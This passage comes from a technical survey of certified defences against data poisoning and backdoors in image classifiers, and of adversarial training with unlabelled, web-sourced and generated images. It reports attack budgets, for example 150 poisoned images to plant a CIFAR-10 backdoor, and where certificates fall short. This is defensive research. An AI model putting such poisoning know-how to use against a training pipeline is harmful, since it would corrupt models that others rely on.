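Unlike Sever's guarantee, the DPA certificate applies to each prediction separately and assumes nothing about the data. A defender can compute it from the votes of networks trained on poisoned data. If the certificate is 45, training on any dataset within 45 changes of the defender's gives the same prediction. That includes the clean dataset if the attacker made at most 45 changes. The guarantee also holds for an input with a trigger, but it only ensures the prediction that clean training would have given, which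 may be wrong. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the protection against backdoors assumes the trigger doesn't already fool networks trained on clean data.

### Sharing the images but not the labels

Using more parts raises the highest possible certificate, which is $k/2$, but leaves each network with less data. With 1,000 parts, a CIFAR-10 network trains on about 50 images. If the attacker can change only labels, however, every network can safely use all the images. In the semi-supervised version, SS-DPA, one encoder learns from all the images without using their labels, and a separate classifier for each part is then trained on that part's labels. SS-DPA sorts the images by their pixel values and assigns them to the parts in turn.

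A flipped label affects only the classifier that trains on it, because it leaves the encoder and the sorted order unchanged. A flip therefore counts as one change instead of two. Altering an image, however, can change the encoder that all the classifiers share, and so could change every vote. It can also change the sorted order and move many other images to new parts. The certificate therefore doesn't cover even one altered image, and the defender has to trust the inputs, which attackers can also poison.

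The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs (GTSRB, with 43 classes). "Changes" and "flips" are the attack sizes at which certified accuracy is 50%. The other figures are percentage accuracy without an attack.

| Data | Parts | DPA, accuracy | DPA, one network | DPA, changes | SS-DPA, accuracy | SS-DPA, one network | SS-DPA, flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
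| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85 | 76.97 | 448 | 95.62 | 80.77 | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36 | 49.54 | 509 | 93.90 | 57.65 | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16 | 56.39 | 9 | 90.89 | 89.06 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65 | 35.17 | 5 | 90.33 | 86.25 | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52 | 23.20 | – | 89.02 | 75.83 | 392 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.20 | 73.94 | 20 | 97.09 | 96.35 | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.90 | 35.64 | 4 | 96.76 | 94.96 | 50 |
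| GTSRB | 200 | – | – | – | 96.34 | 91.54 | 99 |
| GTSRB | 400 | – | – | – | 95.80 | 83.60 | 176 |

Voting makes up for weak networks when their mistakes differ. When DPA splits the MNIST training set into 3,000 parts, a single network is right only half the time, but the ensemble reaches 93% accuracy because the wrong votes are spread over nine classes.

On CIFAR-10, DPA's certificate shrinks from nine changes to five when the number of parts rises from 50 to 250, because the networks become too weak. SS-DPA's certificate keeps growing, and with 50 parts it reaches the maximum of 25. Unlabelled data explain only part of the difference, since SS-DPA also used a different network and trained its encoder for 1,000 epochs.

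The MNIST comparison is cleaner because DPA and SS-DPA used the same network design. At 3,000 parts, the figure rose from 509 with DPA to 645 with SS-DPA. It was 606 when Levine and Feizi formed SS-DPA's parts by hashing instead of sorting, so about 70% of the gain came from the shared images and the rest from more equal parts. Shared images help most when each network has few labels, and at 1,200 parts they accounted for only about a third of a much smaller gain. The table also understates SS-DPA's advantage against label flips, since DPA counts each flip as two changes.

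Shared images helped most in a test with only the digits 1 and 7. The method grouped the 13,007 images into two clusters without using labels, then counted each label as a vote on which digit each cluster represented. Accuracy was 95.5%, and every correct prediction was guaranteed to stay the same even if 5,952 labels (45.8%) were flipped.

The certificates against attackers who can also change images are far too small to cover the backdoors described earlier. Qi and colleagues needed only 150 poisoned images to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, but DPA's guarantee covers nine insertions for half the test images. An attack beyond the certified size may still fail. Certified accuracy is also calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of poisons for each test input, so a single poisoned dataset would usually do less damage overall.

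### The lethal dose conjecture

Some of this weakness may be unavoidable. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, consider a training set of $N$ examples and a particular test input. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best possible method would usually classify that input correctly. They conjecture that an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any method to guessing on the input by inserting or removing a number of examples of order

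$$\frac{N}{n}$$

In the earlier example, 0.1% of photographs are taken at night, so a learner needs about 1,000 photographs to expect to see one. Suppose the learner can tell whether the animals in night photographs are dogs or wolves only by learning from labelled night photographs. A dataset of 50,000 photographs contains about 50 of these, and an attacker who replaces them controls everything the learner can find out about night photographs. More data of the same kind would raise the number of photographs the attacker has to replace, but not the fraction of the dataset.

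Wang and colleagues generalize the argument by comparing two possible clean distributions, such as one where the night animals are dogs and one where they are wolves. If the total variation distance between them is $\delta$, telling them apart takes at least about $1/\delta$ examples. An attacker can make $N$ examples from one look like $N$ examples from the other by changing about $\delta N$ of them. In the example, $\delta$ is 0.001, which gives the same 1,000 examples needed and 50 examples changed.

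The conjecture has been proved for simplified tasks. In one, the images form perfect clusters and the learner only has to name them. In another, the inputs have nothing in common and the learner has to memorise each label. In a third, each class follows a bell-shaped distribution. The conjecture remains unproven for ordinary image classification.

If the conjecture is true, voting is close to the best possible defence against general poisoning. Splitting the data into about $N/n$ parts leaves each network with enough examples to be right most of the time, and the certificate can then also be of order $N/n$. Improving it substantially would require networks that need less data. Wang and colleagues changed how the networks augment their training images, which doubled DPA's certified robustness on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. The conjecture also fits SS-DPA's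 results, because a classifier on top of a good encoder needs few labels.

### Better votes and their cost

Later methods get larger certificates from the same data. *Finite aggregation* trains the networks on sets of data that overlap in a fixed pattern. Each poison then reaches several networks, but different poisons often reach some of the same ones, and the attacker gains nothing by changing the same network's vote twice. According to *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), this raised the share of test images with a certificate by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs.

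*Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round, in which every network chooses between the two leading classes according to which one it scores higher. Suppose 40 of 100 networks vote "cat", 30 vote "dog" and 30 vote for other classes. The gap of 10 votes certifies the result against at most five changes. If 25 of the last 30 networks score "cat" above "dog", the second round ends 65 to 35, and the attacker would need at least 15 changes to reverse it. The attacker might need fewer changes to alter which classes reach the second round, so the certificate has to cover both attacks.

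Training many networks need not take longer than training one. Computation grows roughly with the square of a network's width, so Wang and Feizi divided the width of each of their $k$ networks by $\sqrt{k}$. On 1.28 million ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, training 16 narrow networks took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide network. Classifying the 50,000 test images took 78 seconds instead of 14. But 16 networks can guarantee an answer against at most eight changes to the training set, or about 0.0006% of it. Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of networks by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples the task requires, the same ratio as in the conjecture.

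Voting can also reduce errors when more data are poisoned than its guarantee covers. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) reports that, with 15 parts, targeted errors stayed below 1% when up to 15% of the data were poisoned and reached 28% when 40% were poisoned. Fifteen networks can guarantee against at most seven changes to the data, so the low error rates are evidence only about the attack tested.

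*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to data whose examples aren't independent, such as linked papers in a citation network. It assigns each link or label to one part of the data, so changing a link or label affects only one model and the usual vote count applies.

### Bounding every possible training run

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) certifies a single network instead of an ensemble. Alongside normal training, the method keeps lower and upper limits for every parameter that contain any value the parameter could have reached under a permitted attack. At each step, it bounds the possible gradients and widens the limits accordingly. After training, a prediction is safe if every network within the limits gives the same answer.

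The limits widen quickly. Suppose the attacker controls five examples in each batch of 100, each example's gradient for a parameter lies between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. The five examples can shift the average gradient by up to 0.1, which moves the parameter by up to 0.01 per step, or 1 after 100 steps. The real limits are wider, because uncertainty about the parameters also makes the gradients on clean examples uncertain. Large batches and short training limit this growth. The method also assumes the worst case for every parameter at once, which no single attack could achieve.

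Sosnin and colleagues compared their method with DPA under label flips on MNIST and found no setting in which it gave the better certificate. However, the DPA ensemble had 3,000 networks, while their method bounds a single training run and typically took less than twice as long as ordinary training. The method works best when most of the network stays fixed. In one test, they retrained only the final layer of a retinal scan classifier on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a rare disease class. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before retraining until an attacker could change about 600 labels per batch.

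A successor, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), describes this approach as complementary to voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general method for unmodified training that is both sound and complete, meaning that it certifies a prediction exactly when no permitted attack can change it. Exact answers are likely to keep requiring a lot of computation, though. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that finding the exact robustness is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time.

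### Certificates that look inside the voters

DPA's certificate assumes that a single change to a network's training data can flip its vote, which is often too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) first work out how many label flips each network can withstand, then find the fewest flips that would change the overall result. Suppose ten networks all vote "cat", and each needs 40 flips to switch to "dog". If "dog" wins ties, the attacker must switch five networks, which takes 200 flips, whereas DPA's certificate would guarantee the answer against only four.

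To count the flips for one network, they use the fact that an extremely wide network behaves like a simpler model based on similarities between examples. With strong enough regularisation and two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the prediction for a test input $t$ is the sign of

$$\sum_i y_i\,Q(t,x_i)$$

where $Q$ measures similarity. This is itself a vote, in which each training label has a fixed weight. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the current answer, one after another, until the answer changes.

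On CIFAR-10, one such ensemble had a median certificate of 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the median fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200. A single network trained on all of CIFAR-10 still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, whereas 1,000 voters under the original certificate can't guarantee anything beyond 500 flips.

These results weaken the case for splitting data into many parts when the attacker can change only labels, but they don't beat the 2020 results on every measure. On CIFAR-10, SS-DPA's figure of 392 flips is higher than Mohgaonkar and colleagues' median of 219, even though SS-DPA's figure counts all test images and theirs counts only those classified correctly. The exact count also applies only in the limit of infinite width and, like SS-DPA, relies on a trusted encoder.

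### Random samples and noise against backdoors

A certificate can cover more poisons if it limits how much each one changes an image. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, train each network on a random sample of the data and add noise to both the training images and the test image. If 2% of the data are poisoned, a sample of 100 contains two poisons on average. The noise then has to hide only those two changes and the trigger in the test image. RAB, an earlier method, trains every network on the full dataset, so its noise has to hide all the poisons.

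Rose and Oprea tested backdoors on the digits 1 and 7. The attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by a Euclidean distance of at most 1, which is enough to turn one black pixel white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. With 2% of the training images poisoned, certified accuracy was above 45%, while RAB's fell to zero at the first poisoning level tested above 0.5%. This is a large improvement over RAB, but the guarantee is still weak because a classifier that always answers "1" would be right on about half the images whatever the attacker did.

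The certificates hold with high probability, not certainty, because the vote is estimated from a finite number of random samples. The estimates used 10,000 networks on MNIST and 1,000 on CIFAR-10. The benefit of limiting the change to each poisoned image also shrinks quickly as the limit rises. In a test on MNIST without triggers, when each poisoned image could change by a length of up to 1, the certificate was much larger than plain random sampling could give. At a limit of 2, it was almost no better than a certificate that lets the attacker alter the poisoned images without limit.

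## Adversarial training with unlabelled and generated images

Voting limits what an attacker can achieve by changing the training set. Adversarial examples change only the test input, and adversarial training, the standard defence against them, seems to need far more data than ordinary training. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) describes a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255 on nearly all of its training images but on only 46% of test images. The network classified 87% of unaltered test images correctly. Unlabelled images could provide extra data without the expense of labelling, if a network can learn robustness from them.

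### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied the gap in a model simple enough to solve. An input has $d$ values and belongs to class $y=+1$ or $y=-1$:

$$x = y\,\mu + \sigma z, \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The two classes are bell-shaped clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the attacker can change each value by at most $\rho$.

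Suppose $d$ is 10,000, every entry of $\mu$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma$ is 10. A single value is almost useless for predicting the class, because the noise is ten times the signal. But a learner who knew $\mu$ could multiply each value by the matching entry of $\mu$ and add up the results. For class +1 this score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of 1,000, so it is almost always positive. An attack with $\rho=0.5$ lowers the average to 5,000, which is still five standard deviations above zero. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the difficulty is finding it from examples.

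The natural estimate of $\mu$ is the average of $y_i x_i$ over the labelled examples, and its typical accuracy is easy to calculate here.

| Labelled examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 25 | almost 100% | 68% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

Weights estimated from one example are mostly noise, with an average size of about 8 instead of 1. On ordinary inputs, their effects largely cancel out. The attacker matches the direction of each change to the sign of its weight, so the changes add up and move the score by about 40,000, while the average score is only 10,000.

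Schmidt and colleagues prove that, with somewhat less noise than this, one example is enough for 99% ordinary accuracy, and on the order of $\rho^2\sqrt{d}$ examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. No algorithm can manage with far fewer, because with fewer than about $\rho^2\sqrt{d}/\log d$ examples the expected robust accuracy is barely above the 50% that a classifier gets by always giving the same answer.

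The lower bound holds because one example gives the learner little information about $\mu$. Suppose the entries of $\mu$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution. After one example with $\sigma=10$, the best guess for each entry is typically about 0.1 in size, and probably none of the 10,000 guesses exceeds 0.5. An attacker with $\rho=0.5$ can therefore subtract the whole guess from an input of class +1 and add it to an input of class −1. A learner with only that one example cannot then tell the two classes apart.

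The gap depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every value is 1 or −1, like the black and white pixels of a scanned digit. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but rounding each value to 1 or −1 before classification undoes the attack, so the extra examples are no longer needed. This may be why robust networks appeared for handwritten digits long before they did for photographs.

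### Averaging out wrong pseudo-labels

The extra examples don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, set the noise in the Gaussian model so that $n_0$ labelled examples give an ordinary error of at most one third. With labels alone, $4n_0\rho^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ examples are enough to reduce the robust error to 1 in 1,000. With unlabelled data, the same robust error takes only $n_0$ labelled examples and

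$$\tilde n \;\ge\; 288\,n_0\,\rho^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$$

unlabelled ones. In the example above, $n_0$ is 1, so the formulas give either 100 labelled examples or one labelled and 7,200 unlabelled. Both results assume that $\rho^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough. Uesato and colleagues independently proved a similar result, in which one label is enough.

The proof uses the labelled examples to build a rough classifier, which gives every unlabelled example a pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$. The final weights are the average of the unlabelled examples multiplied by their pseudo-labels:

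$$\frac{1}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i \tilde x_i \;=\; \gamma\,\mu \;+\; \frac{\sigma}{\tilde n}\sum_i \tilde y_i z_i$$

Here $\gamma$ is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. A correct pseudo-label contributes $\mu$ and a wrong one contributes $-\mu$, so mistakes shorten the first term. It still points in the direction of $\mu$ as long as the rough classifier is right more than half the time.

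The pseudo-labels depend on the noise, because noise causes the rough classifier's mistakes, so the second term need not shrink towards zero as it would if they were independent. But a linear classifier responds to noise in only one direction, so the noise in the other $d-1$ directions averages out as usual. Carmon and colleagues show that $\gamma$ is very likely to be at least 1/6. When it is, the direction of the average gets closer to that of $\mu$ as the number of unlabelled examples grows.

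The constant 288 is pessimistic. A rough classifier that is right 84% of the time gives $\gamma=0.68$. The signal is 0.68 times as strong and the noise is unchanged, so the learner needs $1/0.68^2\approx2.2$ times as many examples. One label and about 220 unlabelled examples should do as well as 100 labelled ones. If a third of the pseudo-labels were wrong, the factor would be 9, and if half were wrong, no amount of data would help.

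This argument applies only to two classes in the Gaussian model. With ten classes, a rough classifier that often mislabels cats as dogs would pull the average for "dog" towards cats, and more data would not correct this error. Experiments are needed to determine whether the method works on photographs.

### Robust self-training

Carmon and colleagues turned the proof into a method for deep networks:

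1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the labelled images.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled image a pseudo-label.
3. Train a new network on all the images with a loss that demands robustness.

The first network only has to be accurate, so there is no reason to make it robust at some cost in accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was right on 96.0% of test images. The loss in step 3 comes from TRADES, a variant of adversarial training:

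$$\ell(f_\theta(x),y) \;+\; \beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term rewards a correct answer on the unchanged image. The second measures how far the worst allowed change can move the predicted probabilities $p_\theta$, and $\beta=6$ sets its weight.

The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web search results from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of them show none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier with an eleventh class for everything else. After removing near-copies of test images, they took the 50,000 images the classifier most confidently assigned to each of the ten classes. Every training batch was half labelled images and half pseudo-labelled ones.

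The table gives accuracy in per cent. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and the robust figure is the lowest accuracy under several versions of PGD and one other attack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Extra images | No attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | None | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Adversarial pre-training | ImageNet, labelled | 87.1 | 57.4 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 96.4 | 0 |
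| Robust self-training | 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7 | 62.5 |

Robust self-training beat the best earlier result by 5 points and TRADES by 7. Ordinary self-training on the same images produced no robustness, so the extra images help only if the network is also trained for stability. New images were necessary too, since two popular ways of altering the existing ones, which help ordinary training a lot, left robust accuracy at 51% or below. The extra images also prevented the fall in robust accuracy that otherwise occurred late in training as the network overfitted.

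Carmon and colleagues checked the robust accuracy by tuning PGD against their own network. Increasing the restarts from 5 to 20 lowered its accuracy only from 62.5% to 62.3%. However, they didn't try 1,000 restarts, which had lowered the ImageNet network's accuracy to 52.9% on a tenth of the test set.

Carmon and colleagues measured certified accuracy by training with random noise instead of the worst allowed change and applying randomised smoothing. The unlabelled images raised certified accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%.

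The SVHN dataset of house numbers allows a direct comparison between pseudo-labels and true labels, because it has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 extra ones that are already labelled. Under PGD with a limit of 4/255, accuracy was 75.3% with the core images alone, 86.0% with the extra images and pseudo-labels, and 86.4% with the extra images and their true labels. Adding the pseudo-labelled images also raised certified accuracy by 4 to 5 points, to within a point of the result with true labels. However, the extra images are easy and only 1.6% of their pseudo-labels were wrong, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when pseudo-labels are poor.

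### Separating stability from correct labels

Uesato and colleagues tested poor pseudo-labels directly. Their approach starts from the observation that an attack can only succeed if the network was already wrong or its prediction is unstable:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{ordinary error} \;+\; \Pr[\text{an allowed change alters the prediction}]$$

The network with 87% ordinary and 46% robust accuracy has an ordinary error of 13% and a robust error of 54%, so instability accounts for at least 41 points. The instability term depends only on the network's predictions, so training can reduce it on any image, labelled or not.

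*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* compares two ways of using unlabelled images. The label-free method penalises any difference between the predictions for an image and for its worst allowed variant. The fixed-label method assigns pseudo-labels first and then runs adversarial training on them, much as robust self-training does. UAT++ combines the two. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent under a 20-step gradient attack. CIFAR-10 had 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and SVHN had 1,000 labelled and 60,000 unlabelled images and a limit of 0.01.

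| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 32.5 | 66.0 |
| Label-free stability added | about 45 | about 83 |
| UAT++ | 54.1 | 84.4 |
| True labels for all images | 55.5 | 86.2 |

Uesato and colleagues say that UAT++ captures more than 95% of the improvement that true labels would bring. Based on the figures in the table, it captures 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN.

Stability alone gave nearly all the gain on SVHN but only about 60% of it on CIFAR-10. Carmon and colleagues found the same shortfall on CIFAR-10 using all 50,000 labels and 500,000 extra images. Their label-free version reached 56.5%, hardly better than TRADES, while fixed pseudo-labels reached 62.5%. They suggest that accurate pseudo-labels provide a direct training signal, and that a robust network's own predictions are never accurate enough to guide it as well.

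Uesato and colleagues corrupted pseudo-labels in a set of 16,000 CIFAR-10 images to test how accurate they have to be. Robust accuracy hardly changed until about a fifth of the labels were wrong. With half of them wrong at random, it fell by less than 10 points and was still 8 points above the best result without unlabelled images. A weak classifier's pseudo-labels are a harder test because their errors are systematic. With 48% of these wrong, the advantage was 6.3 points. With ordinary training on the same kind of pseudo-labels, accuracy fell by 0.78 points for every additional percentage point of errors.

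This tolerance fits the idea that networks mainly learn stability from unlabelled images. A network trained on a photograph of a cat with the pseudo-label "dog" still learns not to change its answer when a few pixels change.

### When more images make the network worse

The source of the images matters more than their labels. When Uesato and colleagues drew the 32,000 unlabelled images from Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell by 5.5 points to 48.6%, still far above the roughly 32% from labelled images alone. They then added larger sets of images to the full labelled training set. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. MultiTargeted is a stronger attack than the 20-step attack.

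| Extra images | Network depth | No attack | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 34 | 84.9 | 57.1 | 52.6 |
| 100,000 | 34 | 86.0 | 59.4 | 52.6 |
| 200,000 | 34 | 85.9 | 62.2 | 53.4 |
| 500,000 | 34 | 78.3 | 58.0 | 49.0 |
| 200,000 | 106 | 86.5 | 63.7 | 56.3 |

With 500,000 extra images, the network was less accurate than TRADES both without an attack and under the stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to images that belong to none of the ten classes, which become more common as lower-ranked images are included.

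The choice of attack also changes the conclusion. At equal depth, 200,000 images seem to add 5 points under the weaker attack but add less than 1 point under MultiTargeted. The paper reports an improvement of almost 4 points, most of which came with the deeper network. The comparison has no network of that depth trained on labelled images alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the data. But with the larger training sets, the shallower networks couldn't fit even the training images under attack, so depth and data may only help together. Carmon and colleagues didn't use MultiTargeted, which would probably have lowered their figures as well.

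Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 Tiny Images, and their network improved. One likely reason is that they selected images with a network that had an eleventh class for irrelevant ones. Uesato and colleagues selected images by search keyword and by the confidence of a ten-class network, which assigns even irrelevant images to one of its classes. Carmon and colleagues estimate that 90–95% of their selected images were relevant, although many of those selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal.

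They measured the effect of irrelevant images by mixing in random ones. Robust accuracy still improved noticeably when half the images were relevant, and with about 80% relevant the gain was nearly as large as with only relevant images. When all the images were irrelevant, there was almost no gain, but they did not harm adversarial training, perhaps because half of every batch was still labelled. Training for certified accuracy was more sensitive and suffered when 20% or fewer of the images were relevant.

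The Gaussian model predicts a larger effect from irrelevant examples. If only a share $\alpha$ of the unlabelled examples carry any signal, the first term of the average shrinks to $\alpha\gamma\mu$ while the noise stays the same. The learner then needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many examples in total, or four times as many when half are irrelevant. This assumes that irrelevant examples are pure noise, which cancels out. Web images that all mislead the network in the same way would not cancel out, and neither would deliberately poisoned images.

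Even relevant images bring diminishing returns. In Carmon and colleagues' tests, adding 100,000 images gave about half the gain of adding 500,000. They warn against extrapolating from these results, because they hadn't tuned the training for each amount, and adding 40,000 images gave a worse result than adding none.

### Selecting images near the boundary

If the benefit flattens out, a small, well-chosen subset might be enough. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) keep 10% to 20% of the unlabelled images, mostly those that are hard for the network to classify. A small change can push such an image over the boundary between two classes, whereas an image deep inside its class is already safe.

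Their most effective selection method clusters the images by their representations in the pseudo-labelling network. It then compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest cluster centres. An image whose distances are nearly equal, such as 3.0 and 3.1, probably lies near a boundary and is a good candidate, unlike one with distances of 1.0 and 5.0. The method also keeps some images far from any boundary, so that the network doesn't overfit to borderline cases. Choosing the images with the least confident predictions was simpler but worked less well, possibly because networks are often overconfident.

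Ghosh and colleagues report almost the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, at perturbation limits of about 8/255 and 4/255, when training with a fifth to a tenth of the unlabelled images instead of the full set. Total running time fell to a quarter to a third of the original. Each epoch processed 50,000 images regardless of dataset size, so the time saved came from running fewer epochs. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked after about 100 epochs with the reduced set and about 200 with the full one.

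Borderline images are also the most likely to have wrong pseudo-labels, and an image that belongs to no class may lie between two clusters too. Selecting borderline images can therefore pick up corrupt examples along with hard ones, as worst-case training does. The selection may still work because training tolerates some wrong pseudo-labels, as Uesato and colleagues measured. But their larger sets of web images did harm, so the selection is probably safer on a collection from which irrelevant images have already been removed.

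### Generated images

Newer methods generate their extra images instead of collecting them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from photographs, and can then produce a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. If the images have no class labels, an ordinary classifier assigns pseudo-labels, and adversarial training proceeds as before.

According to Ghosh and colleagues, a method by Gowal and colleagues reached about 65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 using 100 million generated images, or 2,000 for every original one. Ghosh and colleagues needed about four hours to generate a million images on one processor, so 100 million would take more than two weeks. They say the best current methods of this kind use several hundred million. They also fine-tuned a diffusion model to produce borderline images directly, which avoids generating many images and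 discarding most of them. This again preserved most of the robustness with much less data.

Generated images can help even when the generator has seen only the original training set. This is surprising because Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound applies to every algorithm, including one that trains a generator on the $n$ examples and then learns from its output. In the Gaussian model, generated examples therefore can't replace real ones. Photographs must differ from that model in a way that makes generated images useful. Generated images may help because a diffusion model's design suits natural images, so that it fills the gaps between training images with plausible new ones. They may also help because ordinary adversarial training makes poor use of the data it has, as the overfitting in Carmon and colleagues' tests suggests.

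Better generators should then give more robust networks, and the available evidence supports this. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 study, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, in which Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on generated CIFAR-10 images. They found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack and PGD grows with network size and the amount of data, although low-quality images limited the benefit of more data. Robust accuracy levels off near 90%, partly because some attacked images also fool people. A target of 100% is wrong if a permitted change can make a cat look like a dog to a person.

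### Scale without adversarial training

Zimmerli and colleagues asked whether sheer scale makes a network robust without adversarial training. They tested 36 existing image models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, with coloured masks, pasted objects, blur and other corruptions, artistic renderings, and random shifts in colour or brightness. For a training set of $N$ images, the average attack success rate in per cent roughly followed

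$$55.5 - 3.2\log_{10} N$$

so ten times as much data lowered the success rate by 3.2 percentage points.

Most of this effect comes from model size, since larger models usually also train on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues separated the two, ten times as much data improved the result by only 0.46 points, while ten times as many parameters improved it by 12.5. At that rate, going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the whole range, adds about 2 points. The choice of images seems to matter more than their number. The most robust model, with an average attack success rate of 10.3%, had trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and models trained on about 155 times as many did no better.

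None of these attacks used gradients or searched for the most harmful change, so the results don't apply to the attacks in the earlier tables. The difference can be large, as with the ordinary self-training network, which classified 96.4% of unchanged images correctly but none under PGD.

### Perturbations absent from training

A network trained against small pixel changes may still fail against other kinds of change. Robust self-training still outperformed TRADES when Carmon and colleagues varied the limit on pixel changes from about 2/255 to 10/255, but these changes were all of the same type.

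Their certified results do cross from one type to another. The certificate covers any change of Euclidean length up to 0.435. A change of at most 2/255 in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values has a length of at most

$$\tfrac{2}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.435$$

so the guarantee covers both types, although the network trained only on random noise. This works only because the second set of changes fits inside the first. A mask or a shift in colour is usually far too large.

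Zimmerli and colleagues provide some evidence about image changes that differ from those used in training. They fine-tuned networks on photographs, half of which had semi-transparent geometric masks laid over them. The networks also became more robust to masks with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to masks in new colours. The noise patches that Geiping and colleagues simulated had a similar limitation.

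## Adversarial robustness of representations learned without labels

Robust self-training still needs a classifier to guess labels for the extra images, and it produces a network for a single task. Self-supervised learning produces an encoder that many tasks can share, so a robust one would be more widely useful. *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime* (Gowal, Huang et al., 2021) measured how robust such encoders are. One encoder was trained with BYOL, which learns to predict the representation of one altered copy of an image from another copy. The other was trained with BYORL, an adversarial version of BYOL. Each was then given a linear classifier on top.

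The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The tests combined several gradient attacks with one that doesn't use gradients. The attacks could change an image by a Euclidean length of up to 128/255, or about 2/255 per colour value if spread evenly.

| Encoder | Linear classifier | No attack | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| BYOL | Adversarially trained | 91.2 | 0.05 |
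| BYORL | Ordinary | 93.2 | 77.1 |
| BYORL | Adversarially trained | 93.0 | 77.6 |

The ordinary encoder had no robustness. When Gowal and colleagues used it to search for similar pictures, a photograph of an aeroplane retrieved images that resembled it, but a perturbed copy that looked the same retrieved pictures of animals.

### How a small change moves a representation far

BYOL and SimCLR train an encoder to ignore crops and colour changes, but their losses don't directly penalise sensitivity to other changes. As in the Gaussian model, an attacker can make many tiny changes add up. If a feature sums an image's 3,072 values with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, changing every value by 8/255 in a random direction typically moves the feature by about 0.17, but matching the directions to the signs of the weights moves it by 9.6. Crops and colour changes almost never produce this pattern, so the encoder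 doesn't learn to ignore it.

A classifier can't undo an attack's effect on the representation it takes as input. If the attack moves an aeroplane's representation onto that of a frog, every classifier gives the two images the same answer and is wrong about at least one. This explains why adversarial training of the linear classifier achieved nothing on top of BYOL. With BYORL, permitted changes to an image move its representation much less, so even an ordinary linear classifier is robust.

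Stability alone does not make a representation useful, because an encoder that gives every image the same representation is perfectly stable. Gowal and colleagues found that one variant of their loss made this collapse more likely.

### Adding a self-supervised task to supervised training

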